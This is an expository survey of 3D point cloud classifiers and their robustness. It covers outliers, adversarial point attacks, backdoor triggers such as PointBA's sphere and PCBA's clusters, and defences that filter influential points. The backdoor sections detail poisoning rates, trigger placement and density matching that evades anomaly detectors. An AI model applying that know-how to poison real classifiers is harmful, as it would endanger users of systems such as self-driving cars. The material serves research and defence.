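# Noisy points and backdoor triggers in 3D point cloud classifiers, and defences that filter out high-risk points

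## Point clouds, the classifiers that read them, and how they are tested

A point cloud is an unordered set of points, each with x, y and z coordinates, that traces the surface of an object or a scene. A point cloud classifier, now almost always a neural network, takes such a set and outputs a label such as "chair" or "car". These classifiers make mistakes when a cloud holds outliers, meaning points that do not belong to the object. Outliers can come from the sensor, the background or an attacker. In an adversarial attack, the attacker computes outliers that make a trained classifier err. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training so that a chosen pattern of points, the trigger, later makes the classifier output a chosen class.

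One family of defences deletes suspicious points before the classifier runs. Older filters use only geometry, for instance deleting points unusually far from their neighbours. *PointCVaR* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2023) instead deletes the points that most influence the classifier's output. How much one point among a thousand can influence the output depends on how the classifier turns the set of points into a label.

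Several kinds of sensor produce point clouds. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds*, name LiDAR scanners, which time the return of laser pulses, and stereo reconstruction, which infers depth from two camera views. Naderi and Bajić (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, add RGB-D cameras, which record distance and colour at each pixel, and list self-driving cars, drones, robotics and healthcare among the users. Point clouds are useful to cars and robots because they measure shape and distance, which a flat photograph does not. Wang and colleagues also observe that recent systems often feed the raw points straight to the classifier because denoising is slow or becomes unstable on noisy data. Any stray points the sensor picks up then reach the network. Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *A Backdoor Attack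 against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, illustrate the danger of misclassification with a car's classifier that labels a pedestrian as another car.

### PointNet and its critical points

The points in a point cloud have no fixed order, unlike the pixels in an image. A program can list n points in n! different ways, and a classifier should give the same answer for all of them. Earlier systems avoided this problem by converting the cloud into a grid of small cubes or a set of rendered pictures. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) built *PointNet*, a network that takes the points directly, and much of the later work on attacks and defences starts from it.

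1. One small network processes every point separately, with the same weights for each. It takes the three coordinates and, through layers of 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024 units, turns them into 1,024 numbers, the point's features.
2. Max pooling merges the points. For each of the 1,024 features, the network keeps the largest value that any point in the cloud attains and discards the rest. The result is one list of 1,024 numbers that describes the whole object.
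3. A second network, with layers of 512 and 256 units, turns this list into one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

If $h$ is the shared network and $\gamma$ the final one, the classifier computes $f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\gamma(\max_i h(x_i))$, where the maximum is taken separately for each feature. A maximum does not depend on the order of its arguments, so the order of the points does not affect the output. Qi and colleagues compared this design with alternatives on ModelNet40, a benchmark of 40 object classes. An ordinary network that took the coordinates as one long list reached 24.2% accuracy, or 45.0% when they sorted the points first. Averaging the features over all points gave 83.8%, and taking the maximum gave 87.1%.

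Using a maximum has a side effect that matters for outliers. In a toy example, a cloud has four points and a network has only two features. The score for "chair" is the first pooled feature, and the score for "lamp" is the second.

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The classifier predicts "chair", by 0.9 to 0.7. Points A and B attain the two maxima, so deleting C and D doesn't change the pooled features. Raising C's second feature from 0.5 to 0.6 doesn't change them either. But deleting A lowers the first maximum to 0.4, which changes the prediction to "lamp".

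A stray fifth point added to the original four has no effect if its features are 0.8 and 0.6, because neither exceeds the existing maximum for that feature. If its features are 0.1 and 1.2, the pooled features become 0.9 and 1.2, and this one bad point out of five makes the classifier label the chair a lamp. Deleting the point restores the correct label, and its influence is easy to detect because the lamp score changes one for one with its second feature. But A, a genuine point on the chair, has just as much influence on the chair score, so a filter that deletes influential points will sometimes delete points like A.

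Qi and colleagues call the points that attain a maximum the critical points, and they prove a general version of the toy result. For any cloud $S$, there is a critical set $C_S$ and a larger set $N_S$ such that every cloud $T$ with $C_S \subseteq T \subseteq N_S$ gets exactly the same output as $S$. The larger set contains every position in space whose features are all at or below the maxima of $S$. They use the theorem to explain robustness, since removing non-critical points or adding points inside $N_S$ does not change the output. An attacker who adds points must therefore place at least one outside $N_S$ to change the pooled features.

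The evidence that critical points are few is empirical. The theorem limits their number to the number of pooled features, which is 1,024, but the standard test cloud also has 1,024 points, so the theorem alone would allow every point to be critical. The pictures in the paper show far sparser sets that follow the skeleton of the object. A deletion test also suggests that few points are critical, since removing half of the points lowered accuracy by 2.4% or 3.8%, depending on how Qi and colleagues chose the points to keep. Added points are a harder test. PointNet kept more than 80% accuracy when outliers made up a fifth of the cloud, but only if it had been trained with outliers.

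The full PointNet has two auxiliary networks that first align the points and their features to a standard pose, which raises accuracy from 87.1% to 89.2%. The network that aligns the points has its own max pooling, so a point that supplies no maximum in the main network can still affect the output by changing the alignment of all the others.

### Networks that use neighbourhoods

PointNet processes each point separately until the pooling step, so it misses fine local structure. Its successors use neighbouring points in different ways.

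*PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) selects well-spread centres, applies a small PointNet to the points within a fixed radius of each centre, and repeats the procedure on the resulting regional features until one list of features describes the whole object. DGCNN (Wang and colleagues) links each point to its nearest neighbours, computes features for each linked pair, and redraws the links at every layer to connect points with similar features. *Point Transformer* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) uses self-attention, which gives each point a weighted sum of the features of its 16 nearest neighbours, with weights that depend on the points themselves.

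Other transformers differ in how far a point's attention extends. In the basic version of the *PCT* (2020) network, every point draws on every other point in the cloud. *GFT* (2025) describes a design that groups each of a set of spread-out centres with its nearest neighbours, turns each group into a token (a single list of numbers), and then applies attention to the tokens.

These additions improve accuracy. On ModelNet40 with 1,024 points and only coordinates as input, PointNet++ reached 90.7% against PointNet's 89.2%, and Zhao and colleagues report 93.7% for their transformer. The additions also make the division in the toy example less clear. Once features depend on neighbours, a stray point can alter the features of genuine points near it, and with attention across the whole cloud it can alter all of them. The transformer of Zhao and colleagues averages the features at the end, where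 PointNet takes a maximum, so every point that remains at that stage contributes. Points therefore differ in how much they influence the result, and a defence has to estimate that influence for each cloud.

### The two datasets

Nearly all tests in this field use two collections of computer-aided design (CAD) models. *3D ShapeNets* (2014) introduced ModelNet, not the similarly named ShapeNet dataset. ModelNet's makers downloaded models from 3D Warehouse and from a search engine that indexed 261 CAD websites, had crowd workers remove miscategorised ones, and then checked each model by hand. The full collection has 151,128 models in 660 categories. For classification, researchers use the ModelNet40 subset, which has 12,311 objects in 40 categories (9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing).

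ShapeNet (Chang, Funkhouser and colleagues, 2015) is a much larger annotated repository, with 220,000 models sorted into 3,135 categories. Point cloud studies usually use a subset with 16 categories, 12,128 training objects and 2,874 test objects.

A CAD model is a mesh of flat faces, so experimenters have to convert it into points. For ModelNet40, Qi and colleagues sampled 1,024 points uniformly over the faces, in proportion to area, and scaled each cloud to fit a sphere of radius one. The PointCVaR tests also use 1,024 points per clean cloud on both datasets, though a cloud with added outliers may have more. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025) still uses the same two datasets, splits and number of points.

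These clouds are cleaner than real scans. They cover the back and underside of the object, which a sensor in one position would miss. Their density is even, whereas the density of real scans varies with distance, perspective and motion, as Qi and colleagues note in *PointNet++*. They also have no background, because the makers of ModelNet removed floors and bystanders by hand. Every outlier in a test was therefore added by the experimenters, who know exactly which points a filter should delete. But good results on these clouds may not carry over to full LiDAR scenes.

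### What the tests count

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test objects that the classifier labels correctly. It is usually calculated over all objects together, so classes with more objects affect it more. PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 is 89.2% by this measure, but 86.2% when averaged over the 40 classes. Class sizes are more uneven in the 16 ShapeNet categories, where Qi and colleagues count 5,271 tables and 55 caps.

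Accuracy after filtering is the share of noisy test inputs that the classifier labels correctly once the filter has removed points from them. Li and colleagues use this as their main measure in PointCVaR. They train a classifier on clean or poisoned data, filter a noisy test set and report accuracy on the filtered clouds. A filter can also do harm by deleting valid points from clean clouds, so a fair test needs to include clean clouds too.

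The third measure, attack success rate (ASR), is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier labels as the attacker wanted. Any wrong label counts as a success for a non-targeted attack, while a targeted attack or a backdoor succeeds only if the classifier outputs the chosen target class.

Papers differ on which inputs they count when measuring the attack success rate (ASR). *PointBA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines the ASR over the whole test distribution, including objects that already belong to the target class. Xiang and colleagues count only objects from one source class that the attacker has picked in advance. Percentages from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

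The choice also explains why accuracy can stay above zero when a backdoor attack always succeeds. Suppose that 100 of the 2,468 ModelNet40 test objects belong to the target class, and that the trigger works every time. The ASR over the whole test set is 100%, but accuracy is 4.1%, because the target class is the correct label for those 100 objects. An accuracy of a few per cent under a backdoor attack can therefore mean that a defence had no effect.

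A low attack success rate (ASR) does not guarantee high accuracy. A filter may remove the trigger along with so much of a chair that the classifier labels it a stool. The attack has failed, which lowers the ASR, but the prediction is still wrong. Such errors reduce accuracy after filtering, so accuracy is a more demanding measure of a defence than ASR.

### Two kinds of attacker

The first kind of attacker adds, moves or deletes points in the test input and leaves the classifier unchanged. How much this attacker knows makes a large difference. Naderi and Bajić distinguish white-box attacks, where the attacker has the classifier's full architecture and parameters, from black-box attacks, where the attacker has access only to its inputs and outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between.

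Xiang and colleagues argue that the threat is much smaller without white-box access. For nine pairs of source and target classes, they computed 32 added points per cloud against their own PointNet, then tested the altered clouds on separately trained classifiers. Depending on the pair, the attack succeeded in 0 to 45% of cases against PointNet++ and 0 to 40.5% against DGCNN. They attribute this to max pooling, since two classifiers may pick very different critical points from the same cloud, and a point that is decisive for one can be irrelevant to the other. These rates probably understate the threat somewhat, because the attacker's PointNet had few training examples (1,000 clouds for the ModelNet40 pairs). But Xiang and colleagues also cite an attack designed to transfer between models whose success rate stayed below 65%, even though its makers had used the victim's training set.

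The second kind of attacker changes the training data. In the scenario of Xiang and colleagues, a classifier is trained on clouds from many contributors, one of whom is malicious. This attacker does not know the network's architecture, cannot touch the training process and never sees the honest contributors' data. The attacker needs only the ability to submit samples and some independently collected data from which to prepare them. In *PointBA*, Li and colleagues distinguish two cases. In a poison-label attack, the attacker alters samples and falsely labels them as the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker expects someone to inspect the labels, so alters only samples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. In both cases, the attacker must also place the trigger in or near the object to be misclassified after the classifier has been trained.

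In an adversarial attack at test time, the defender can trust the classifier but not the point cloud. In a backdoor attack, the defender can trust neither, and cannot detect the backdoor from accuracy on clean clouds. The PointNet that Xiang and colleagues trained without poisoning scored 88.5% on clean ModelNet40 clouds, and their poisoned versions averaged between 88.6% and 88.7%. Under a backdoor attack, a filter that scores points by their influence on the classifier's output therefore has to rely on a model that the attacker helped to train.

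## How stray and adversarial points change a prediction

Outliers can cause a classifier to mislabel objects even when no attacker added them. In the PointCVaR tests, Li and colleagues scattered random points through the ModelNet40 test clouds and ran PointNet on them without a filter. Accuracy fell from around 90% on clean clouds to 5.4%, close to the score of about 4% that a classifier could get by giving every object the same label.

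### Random outliers and the benchmarks that imitate them

*Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (Ren, Pan and Liu, 2022) traces real corruption to the object, the sensor and later processing. Something may hide part of the object, or the viewpoint may change. The sensor may lose points, misplace them or record points where there is no surface. Processing may then misalign scans, crop them badly or leave in some of the background.

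Real scans mix these errors, so it is hard to study one alone. Ren and colleagues therefore reduce them to seven simple operations in their benchmark, ModelNet-C, and apply each to the ModelNet40 test clouds at five levels of severity. Three of the operations rotate, scale or jitter the cloud, two drop points, and two add points. The two that add points are global noise, which places random points anywhere inside the unit sphere that holds the object, and local noise, which expands random points on the object into small clusters. Leftover background is roughly a mixture of global and local noise.

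Local noise lowers accuracy much less than global noise does. In tests by Li and colleagues, PointNet was 52.6% accurate with local noise. On ShapeNet, it was 73.8% accurate with local noise and 11.0% with global noise.

Max pooling explains most of the difference, because a single point can supply the maximum for any of the 1,024 features. An outlier that exceeds the existing maximum for 200 features can displace up to 200 critical points, and a few outliers in different places can supply most of the pooled values.

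An outlier can change the prediction only if it lies outside $N_S$, the region where no feature exceeds the existing maxima. Training on clean clouds does not specifically penalise high feature values in empty space, so a global outlier can easily lie outside that region. A local outlier sits close to a genuine point. Because features vary continuously with position, its features resemble values already in the pool and tend to exceed the maxima by little, if at all.

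Max pooling also makes PointNet unusually tolerant of missing points. Ren and colleagues add up a network's errors over the five severity levels and divide by DGCNN's total. PointNet scores 2.980 for global noise and 1.593 for local noise, but only 0.500, or half as many errors as DGCNN, when points go missing at random.

Other networks that use max pooling cope better with global noise. PointNet++ and RSCNN, which group points within a fixed radius, score 0.614 and 0.712. DGCNN, GDANet, CurveNet and PAConv, which link each point to a set number of nearest neighbours however far away they are, score between 0.871 and 1.346. A fixed radius may help because it keeps distant outliers from being grouped with points on the object, though these networks differ in other ways too.

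*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (2022) introduced a similar benchmark, ModelNet40-C, which holds 75 altered copies of the test set (15 corruptions at five severities). *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects results in which PointNet's accuracy averages 71.6% across the benchmark but only 6.4% when the corruption is background points.

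Tian and colleagues also tested whether better training helps. They scored each point by its Shapley value, its average contribution to the correct class's score over many subsets of the cloud. They deleted the highest-scoring points from the training clouds, distorted the rest and trained on the result, so that the network would learn not to depend on a few points. This raised PointNet++'s average accuracy on ModelNet40-C from 76.6% to 85.1%, and its accuracy with background points from 78.0% to 88.5%. On simulated LiDAR scans, which lose much of the surface, accuracy rose from 31.8% to only 54.1%. A filter that deletes points would help even less there, because the main problem is missing points.

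### Adversarial attacks as an optimisation problem

As *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) showed, the robustness that Qi and colleagues attributed to critical points does not extend to points an attacker has chosen, and attacks aimed at the critical points also succeed. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, had already set out the formulation on which most later attacks build. Given a cloud $x$, the attacker looks for an altered cloud $x'$ that the classifier $F$ assigns to a target class $t'$, while changing the cloud as little as possible:

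$$\min_{x'} D(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x')=t'$$

This is hard to solve directly, so Xiang, Qi and Li minimise a sum instead:

$$f(x')+\lambda D(x,x'), \qquad f(x')=\max\bigl(0,\ \max_{i\neq t'} Z_i(x')-Z_{t'}(x')\bigr)$$

Here $Z_i$ is the classifier's score for class $i$. The term $f$ measures how far the target class's score is below the highest score among the other classes. If the highest score is 5 for "chair" and the target "lamp" scores 3, $f$ is 2, and it reaches zero once the two scores are equal. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between keeping the change small and producing a wrong label. The search follows gradients, the rates at which the sum changes as each coordinate moves, and computing them exactly requires the classifier's parameters.

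The distance $D$ needs some thought, because an altered cloud may have more points than the original. Two measures handle this. Both find, for each point $y$ of the altered cloud $S'$, the nearest point $x$ of the original cloud $S$. The Hausdorff distance takes the largest of these squared distances, and the Chamfer distance takes their average:

$$D_H(S,S')=\max_{y\in S'}\min_{x\in S}\lVert x-y\rVert^2, \qquad D_C(S,S')=\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{y\in S'}\min_{x\in S}\lVert x-y\rVert^2$$

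Suppose a cloud has four points in a row, at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on the x-axis. One attacker adds a fifth point 0.5 above the last one. The new point's squared distance to the original cloud is 0.25 and the other four distances are zero, so the Hausdorff distance is 0.25 and the Chamfer distance is 0.25/5 = 0.05. Another attacker lifts all four original points by 0.1. Every squared distance is then 0.01, so both measures equal 0.01.

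The two measures disagree once the cloud has a realistic number of points:

| Change to a cloud of 1,024 points | Hausdorff | Chamfer |
|---|---|---|
| One added point, 0.5 from the object | 0.25 | 0.00024 |
| Every point moved to 0.1 from its nearest original point | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The lone outlier is 25 times larger than the other change when measured by the Hausdorff distance, but about 41 times smaller when measured by the Chamfer distance. An attack that minimises only the Chamfer distance can therefore leave a few conspicuous outliers, as *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019) points out. Such outliers are also the easiest for a filter to find.

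Papers define these distances differently, so their values are often not comparable. Some do not square the distances between points. Naderi and Bajić give a Chamfer distance that sums instead of averaging and also counts the distances from the original cloud to the altered one. This second direction matters when points are deleted. If half of a chair is deleted, the one-way formulas above give a distance of zero, since every remaining point still coincides with an original.

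### Adding, moving and dropping points

Xiang, Qi and Li attacked PointNet on ModelNet40 by moving existing points or adding separate new ones. Either change made the classifier output the chosen target class every time. They also added compact clusters, shaped as plain balls or miniature objects such as aeroplanes, reasoning that people would accept them as part of the scene. Adding three such shapes produced the target class in 99.3% of cases, two in 98.2% and one in 78.8%. They did not settle how an attacker could place free-floating points near a real object.

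Li and colleagues ran four point-addition attacks on their own PointNet. Its accuracy on ModelNet40 was 0.9% when the attack limited the Hausdorff distance of the added points, 2.4% when it limited the Chamfer distance, 0.4% with added objects and 0.3% with added clusters, compared with 5.4% under random global noise. A network that tolerates random outliers may still have no defence against adversarial points. DGCNN's accuracy was 65.7% under global noise but 1.5% under the Chamfer-limited attack, and PCT's was 49.7% and 0.4%.

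*Beyond Defenses* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2026) compares dropped, added and moved points on the same networks, with 2,048 points per ModelNet40 cloud. The dropping attack removes the 100 points that most influence the output, the adding attack appends 100 computed points, and the moving attack shifts each coordinate by no more than a fixed limit. Two more recent networks are PointMLP and CurveNet, which groups points along curves on the surface.

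| Accuracy (%) | Clean | 100 dropped | 100 added | All may move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 90.0 | 87.9 | 11.6 | 11.4 |
| PointNet++ | 91.3 | 89.4 | 16.5 | 11.6 |
| DGCNN | 91.4 | 89.2 | 25.7 | 7.5 |
| CurveNet | 90.3 | 89.3 | 0.4 | 63.9 |
| PointMLP | 89.7 | 88.9 | 6.3 | 10.8 |

Dropping 5% of the points lowers each network's accuracy by at most about two percentage points, even though the attack picks the most influential ones. This is encouraging for a defence that deletes influential points, since it will also delete some genuine ones. CurveNet is the most robust of the networks to moved points but the least robust to added points, so one attack is not enough to judge a network.

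Alonso and colleagues found real scans harder when they repeated the tests on ScanObjectNN, a dataset of scanned objects with clutter and missing parts. PointNet's accuracy there falls from 67.8% to 0.8% with 100 added points. Their remedy is a training method that gives the network extra information about local curvature and penalises it when small, shape-preserving changes alter its output. Averaged over eight attacks and the five networks, the method adds 20.0 percentage points of accuracy on ModelNet40 but only 8.8 on ScanObjectNN. Its effect is also uneven. Against added points, it raises PointMLP's accuracy from 6.3% to 84.4% on ModelNet40 but lowers DGCNN's from 32.1% to 7.5% on ScanObjectNN.

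### Keeping the changes close to the surface

Early attacks often left stray points around the object that a person or a simple filter could detect. Many later attacks use the distance term to prevent this. *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2021) combines the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances in one objective. The Chamfer term keeps the average change small, while the Hausdorff term penalises the worst outlier. GeoA3, the attack in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, also combines the two distances and accounts for local curvature, which keeps the altered surface smooth.

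*Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) measures distance from the original surface instead of from the original points. The points are only a sample of the surface, so sliding one along it leaves the shape unchanged, but an ordinary coordinate-by-coordinate norm counts the slide as a change. Liu and colleagues therefore build a triangle mesh from the original points and measure the Hausdorff distance to that mesh, which counts only movement off the surface.

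SI-ADV, a shape-invariant attack from 2022, also moves points only along the surface. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* that it uses a map of how sensitive the output is to each point.

Attacks seem to be weaker when they stay close to the original shape. Alonso and colleagues modified their point-moving attack to penalise changes in the distances between neighbouring points. With the penalty, accuracy under attack rose from 11.4% to 32.7% for PointNet and from 7.5% to 44.0% for DGCNN. But such attacks are harder to filter out, because they may leave no outliers to delete.

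Liu and colleagues found that defences which remove points often undo tiny changes spread over the whole cloud. They therefore also tried deforming a few regions visibly while keeping the surface continuous and evenly sampled. Some of these deformed objects still fooled the classifier after point removal, so an attack can be easy to see and still defeat an outlier filter.

### What the attacker must know

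Random noise requires no knowledge of the classifier, and against PointNet it is nearly as damaging as a computed attack. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, or a change that people will overlook, needs more than random noise. GeoA3, the attacks by Xiang, Qi and Li, and those by Liu and colleagues are white-box attacks, which use the classifier's parameters. A query-based attack, such as SI-ADV, needs only the classifier's outputs, but may need a great many. A transfer attack needs neither parameters nor outputs, because the attacker computes the altered cloud on a substitute classifier and hopes that it also fools the real one.

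Until recently this rarely worked. Pang and colleagues computed altered clouds on PointNet and tested them on other networks, using 250 ModelNet40 objects and counting any wrong label as a success. They compared the 2018 attack of Xiang, Qi and Li and GeoA3 with their own attack, CFG:

| Success rate (%) of clouds computed on PointNet | 2018 attack | GeoA3 | CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet itself | 100 | 100 | 100 |
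| PointNet++ | 8.4 | 20.0 | 72.6 |
| DGCNN | 6.8 | 7.2 | 39.3 |
| CurveNet | 1.8 | 5.5 | 29.2 |
| PCT | 0 | 3.3 | 30.4 |

The older attacks fit the substitute too closely. They push its final scores over the boundary using any features that work, including ones that only this network uses. CFG targets the middle-layer features that matter most for the decision. That choice accounts for almost all of the difference, since without it the success rate on PointNet++ drops from 72.6% to 11.6%.

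This result qualifies the view of Xiang, Miller and colleagues that attacks transfer poorly because networks rely on different critical points. Pang and colleagues marked the 200 most important points for several networks and found that they lie largely in the same regions, such as the nose, wings and tail of an aeroplane. Both observations can be true, because two networks may rely on different points of the same wing. An attack that damages the whole wing would then transfer, while one that depends on a few exact positions would not.

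The attacker's advantage is smaller than the table may suggest. CFG could shift points by up to 0.18 in clouds that researchers usually scale to a radius of one, which is large for a change that is supposed to go unnoticed. PointNet is also hard to fool with clouds computed on another model, and those computed on DGCNN succeeded in 29.3% of cases. On ScanObjectNN the success rate against DGCNN rose to 58.3%, but Pang and colleagues attribute the higher rates on real scans to the classifiers' poor performance there.

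Alonso and colleagues report even lower accuracies from an attack that averages the gradients of several substitute models. It reduced accuracy on ModelNet40 to 2.4% for PointNet, 39.2% for DGCNN and 60.8% for CurveNet. Their white-box attack that moves points only reduced PointNet's accuracy to 11.4%. It would be surprising for a pure transfer attack to do better under the same limits, so the substitutes may have included PointNet or a similar model.

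## How a cluster of added points becomes a backdoor trigger

Attacks computed on a substitute classifier often fail on the real one. A backdoor avoids this problem because the real classifier learns the mistake during training. The attacker can then trigger that mistake at any time by adding the same small cluster of points to an object.

*Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* (2024) describes two plausible ways for an attacker's altered samples to reach the training set. Developers may outsource the training, or collect samples from an open repository that the attacker has polluted.

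### Two rules from one training set

Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make a loss $L$ small. The loss for a sample is large when the network gives a low probability to that sample's label. With a backdoor, the total loss has a clean term and a poisoned term:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(X,y)\in D_c} L\bigl(f_\theta(X),\,y\bigr)\;+\sum_{(X,y)\in D_p} L\bigl(f_\theta(G(X)),\,t\bigr)$$

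Here $D_c$ is the set of untouched samples, $D_p$ is the set the attacker altered, $G$ adds the trigger and $t$ is the target class. Most backdoors for point clouds link one trigger to one target class, as *STONE* (2025) notes. *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) writes the objective as a single sum over both sets, as it appears to the person training the network, who does not know that some samples are poisoned.

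The clean term teaches the network to label a chair "chair". The poisoned term teaches it to label anything with the trigger "toilet", if that is the target. The two rules are compatible only if the network detects the trigger. Suppose that 5% of the chairs in a training set carry the trigger and the label "toilet". A network that ignores the trigger cannot tell these chairs from the others, so the best it can do is give every chair a 95% probability of being a chair and 5% of being a toilet. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the sample's label, the average loss is then

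$$-0.95\ln 0.95-0.05\ln 0.05\approx 0.20.$$

A network that detects the trigger can assign almost 100% probability to the training label in both cases, which brings the loss close to zero. Ordinary training therefore favours the backdoor. In tests the trigger works on new objects, which it would not do if the network had lowered its loss by memorising each altered chair instead.

PointNet can learn such a rule easily. Apart from the alignment step, a point's features depend only on its position, so a cluster that is always in the same place produces nearly the same features every time. Training can raise some of those features above the values that genuine points reach, and the final network can then give the target class a higher score when it receives those high values. To check this, Xiang and colleagues passed one poisoned cloud from each of 36 attacks through the backdoored PointNet.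 In all 36 clouds, some of the trigger points were critical points.

### PointBA's sphere

In *PointBA* (2021), Li and colleagues use a small sphere as the trigger. They scale each cloud to fit a cube with sides of length one and place a sphere of radius 0.05 in a corner. The sphere's points replace at most 5% of the object's points, so the cloud still has 1,024 points, of which at most 51 belong to the sphere.

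In the poison-label version, Li and colleagues altered about 5% of the training clouds, roughly 490 of the 9,843 in ModelNet40. They took these clouds from other classes and relabelled them as "toilet", the randomly chosen target class. The attack succeeded in 97.0% to 100% of cases on ModelNet40, depending on the network, and in 97.5% to 100% on the 16-class ShapeNet subset, where the target was "lamp". The choice of target made little difference. When they tried each class of ModelNet10, a ten-class subset, as the target for PointNet++, success rates stayed between 95.8% and 98.5%. The attack also kept working when the sphere's size and position varied somewhat from cloud to cloud.

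Gao and colleagues repeated the attack with 10% of the training set poisoned and a trigger that made up only 1% of the points. It succeeded in 99.4% to 100% of cases across three datasets and four networks. They used the same coordinates for the sphere but scaled their clouds to a unit ball. If they centred the ball on the origin, as is usual, the sphere was near the middle of the object rather than in an empty corner. In that case, the trigger seems to need a consistent position more than an isolated one.

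The backdoor lowered clean accuracy slightly. On ModelNet40, PointNet scored 86.4% with the backdoor and 89.1% without it, and the other three networks lost between 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points. Someone with only the poisoned training set has no clean model for comparison, and would probably not find 86.4% suspicious.

### When the labels stay correct

The clean-label version of PointBA alters only toilets, so an inspector finds no wrong labels. The poisoned term of the loss is then much less useful to the attacker, because the network can label a toilet correctly from its shape alone, without learning the trigger. When Li and colleagues simply added the sphere to objects of the target class, the attack succeeded in only 23.8% of cases on ModelNet10 and 19.0% on the ShapeNet subset.

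To make the shape harder for the network to use, the attack rotated each object by up to 25 degrees before adding the sphere, choosing the rotation that moved the object's features furthest from those of others in its class. The sphere then became a better clue to the label than the shape was. On PointNet++, the success rate rose to 53.8% and 48.6% on the two datasets, compared with 40.2% and 41.0% for random rotations. Across all networks and datasets, it ranged from 46.8% to 82.5%, so the abstract's "around 50%" is a little low.

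This attack can alter only one class, so its success depends on how many objects that class has. Li and colleagues altered half of the target class. In ModelNet10, which has 3,991 training objects in the split given in *Justlookup* (2019), that is about 54 bathtubs or 440 chairs. The success rate was 23.1% with bathtubs as the target and 64.5% with chairs. Class size does not fully explain the results, since the rate was 59.6% with nightstands but 46.2% with toilets, which are more common.

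The clean-label attack is also more fragile, as its success rate fell to as little as 19.9% when the sphere's position varied at random. It requires a clean model to compute the rotations, though the poisoned samples transfer to other models to some extent. Samples prepared with PointNet++ had success rates of 68.1% on PointNet, 60.6% on PointCNN (which applies convolutions to neighbouring points) and 38.3% on DGCNN.

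### PCBA and the choice of position

The attack by Xiang and colleagues, which later papers call PCBA, needs far fewer poisoned samples. *Information Blackhole* (2026) classes its trigger and PointBA's sphere as local clusters, unlike triggers that rotate the object or alter its spectrum. In the ModelNet40 tests, the attacker added 15 poisoned clouds to a training set with 8,843 clean ones, a share of 0.17%. Each attack aimed to make the classifier mislabel objects from one source class, for example chairs as "toilet". In three attacks that Xiang and colleagues examined more closely, eight poisoned clouds were enough for a success rate above 80%.

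With so few samples, the network has to learn the trigger quickly, and the attacker cannot test it on the victim's classifier. The attacker therefore trains a substitute PointNet on independently collected clouds and uses it to find a position close to the source objects where an added point slightly raises the probability of the target class. A cluster placed there already moves a chair slightly towards the target class, so the victim's network has less to learn.

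To test whether the cluster's position matters, Xiang and colleagues ran 50 attacks meant to make a classifier label chairs as toilets, with the cluster at random positions that were all the same average distance from the chairs as the optimised position. The attack succeeded 94.0% of the time with the optimised position and 91.0% with the best random position. With some random positions, it succeeded too rarely to be reliable.

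This test covers only one pair of classes and one cluster shape. The finding also may not extend to other attacks, because *PointBA* did not optimise its sphere's position and still succeeded at least 97% of the time. But PointBA altered about 33 times as many training clouds. A good position probably matters most when the attacker can contribute only a few samples, although the two attacks also differ in other ways.

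The cluster's local shape had little effect on success. Xiang and colleagues tried 32 points spaced evenly on a sphere, 32 placed at random on a sphere, 32 scattered through a ball, and a random half-sphere that imitates the side of a ball facing a scanner. Average success against PointNet on ModelNet40 was between 94.0% and 96.0% for all four. The random clusters differ from cloud to cloud, so the network must have learned roughly where the points are rather than their exact arrangement. This makes a physical trigger more practical, because a scanner records the same ball slightly differently each time.

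Shape mattered much more when the defender used an anomaly detector, which deletes points unusually far from or close to their nearest neighbours. Xiang and colleagues matched the density of the three random clusters to that of the object, but not the density of the evenly spaced sphere. With the detector, the evenly spaced sphere succeeded against PointNet on ModelNet40 in only 2.0% to 63.0% of cases, depending on the pair of classes, because the detector often deleted the whole cluster. The density-matched clusters still succeeded in at least 80% of cases on all three networks tested.

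The evenly spaced sphere did much better on KITTI, a dataset of LiDAR scans from city streets. Xiang and colleagues extracted single vehicles and people from the scans and reduced each to 256 points or fewer. The sphere kept a success rate of at least 85% despite the detector, perhaps because point spacing varies more within a real scan and an unusual cluster is therefore harder to distinguish.

The results for ModelNet40 without a detector, by network, are as follows. The ranges for PCBA cover the averages for the four cluster shapes.

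| Network | PointBA, poison-label: clean accuracy / success (%) | PointBA, clean-label: clean accuracy / success (%) | PCBA: clean accuracy / success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 85.4 / 99.3 | 84.6 / 56.8 | 88.6–88.7 / 94.0–96.0 |
| PointNet++ | 89.1 / 98.6 | 88.7 / 66.0 | 91.0–91.4 / 93.7–96.9 |
| DGCNN | 90.1 / 100 | 89.4 / 50.9 | about 91 / 93.2–96.1 |
| PointCNN | 88.5 / 97.0 | 88.4 / 61.2 | not tested |

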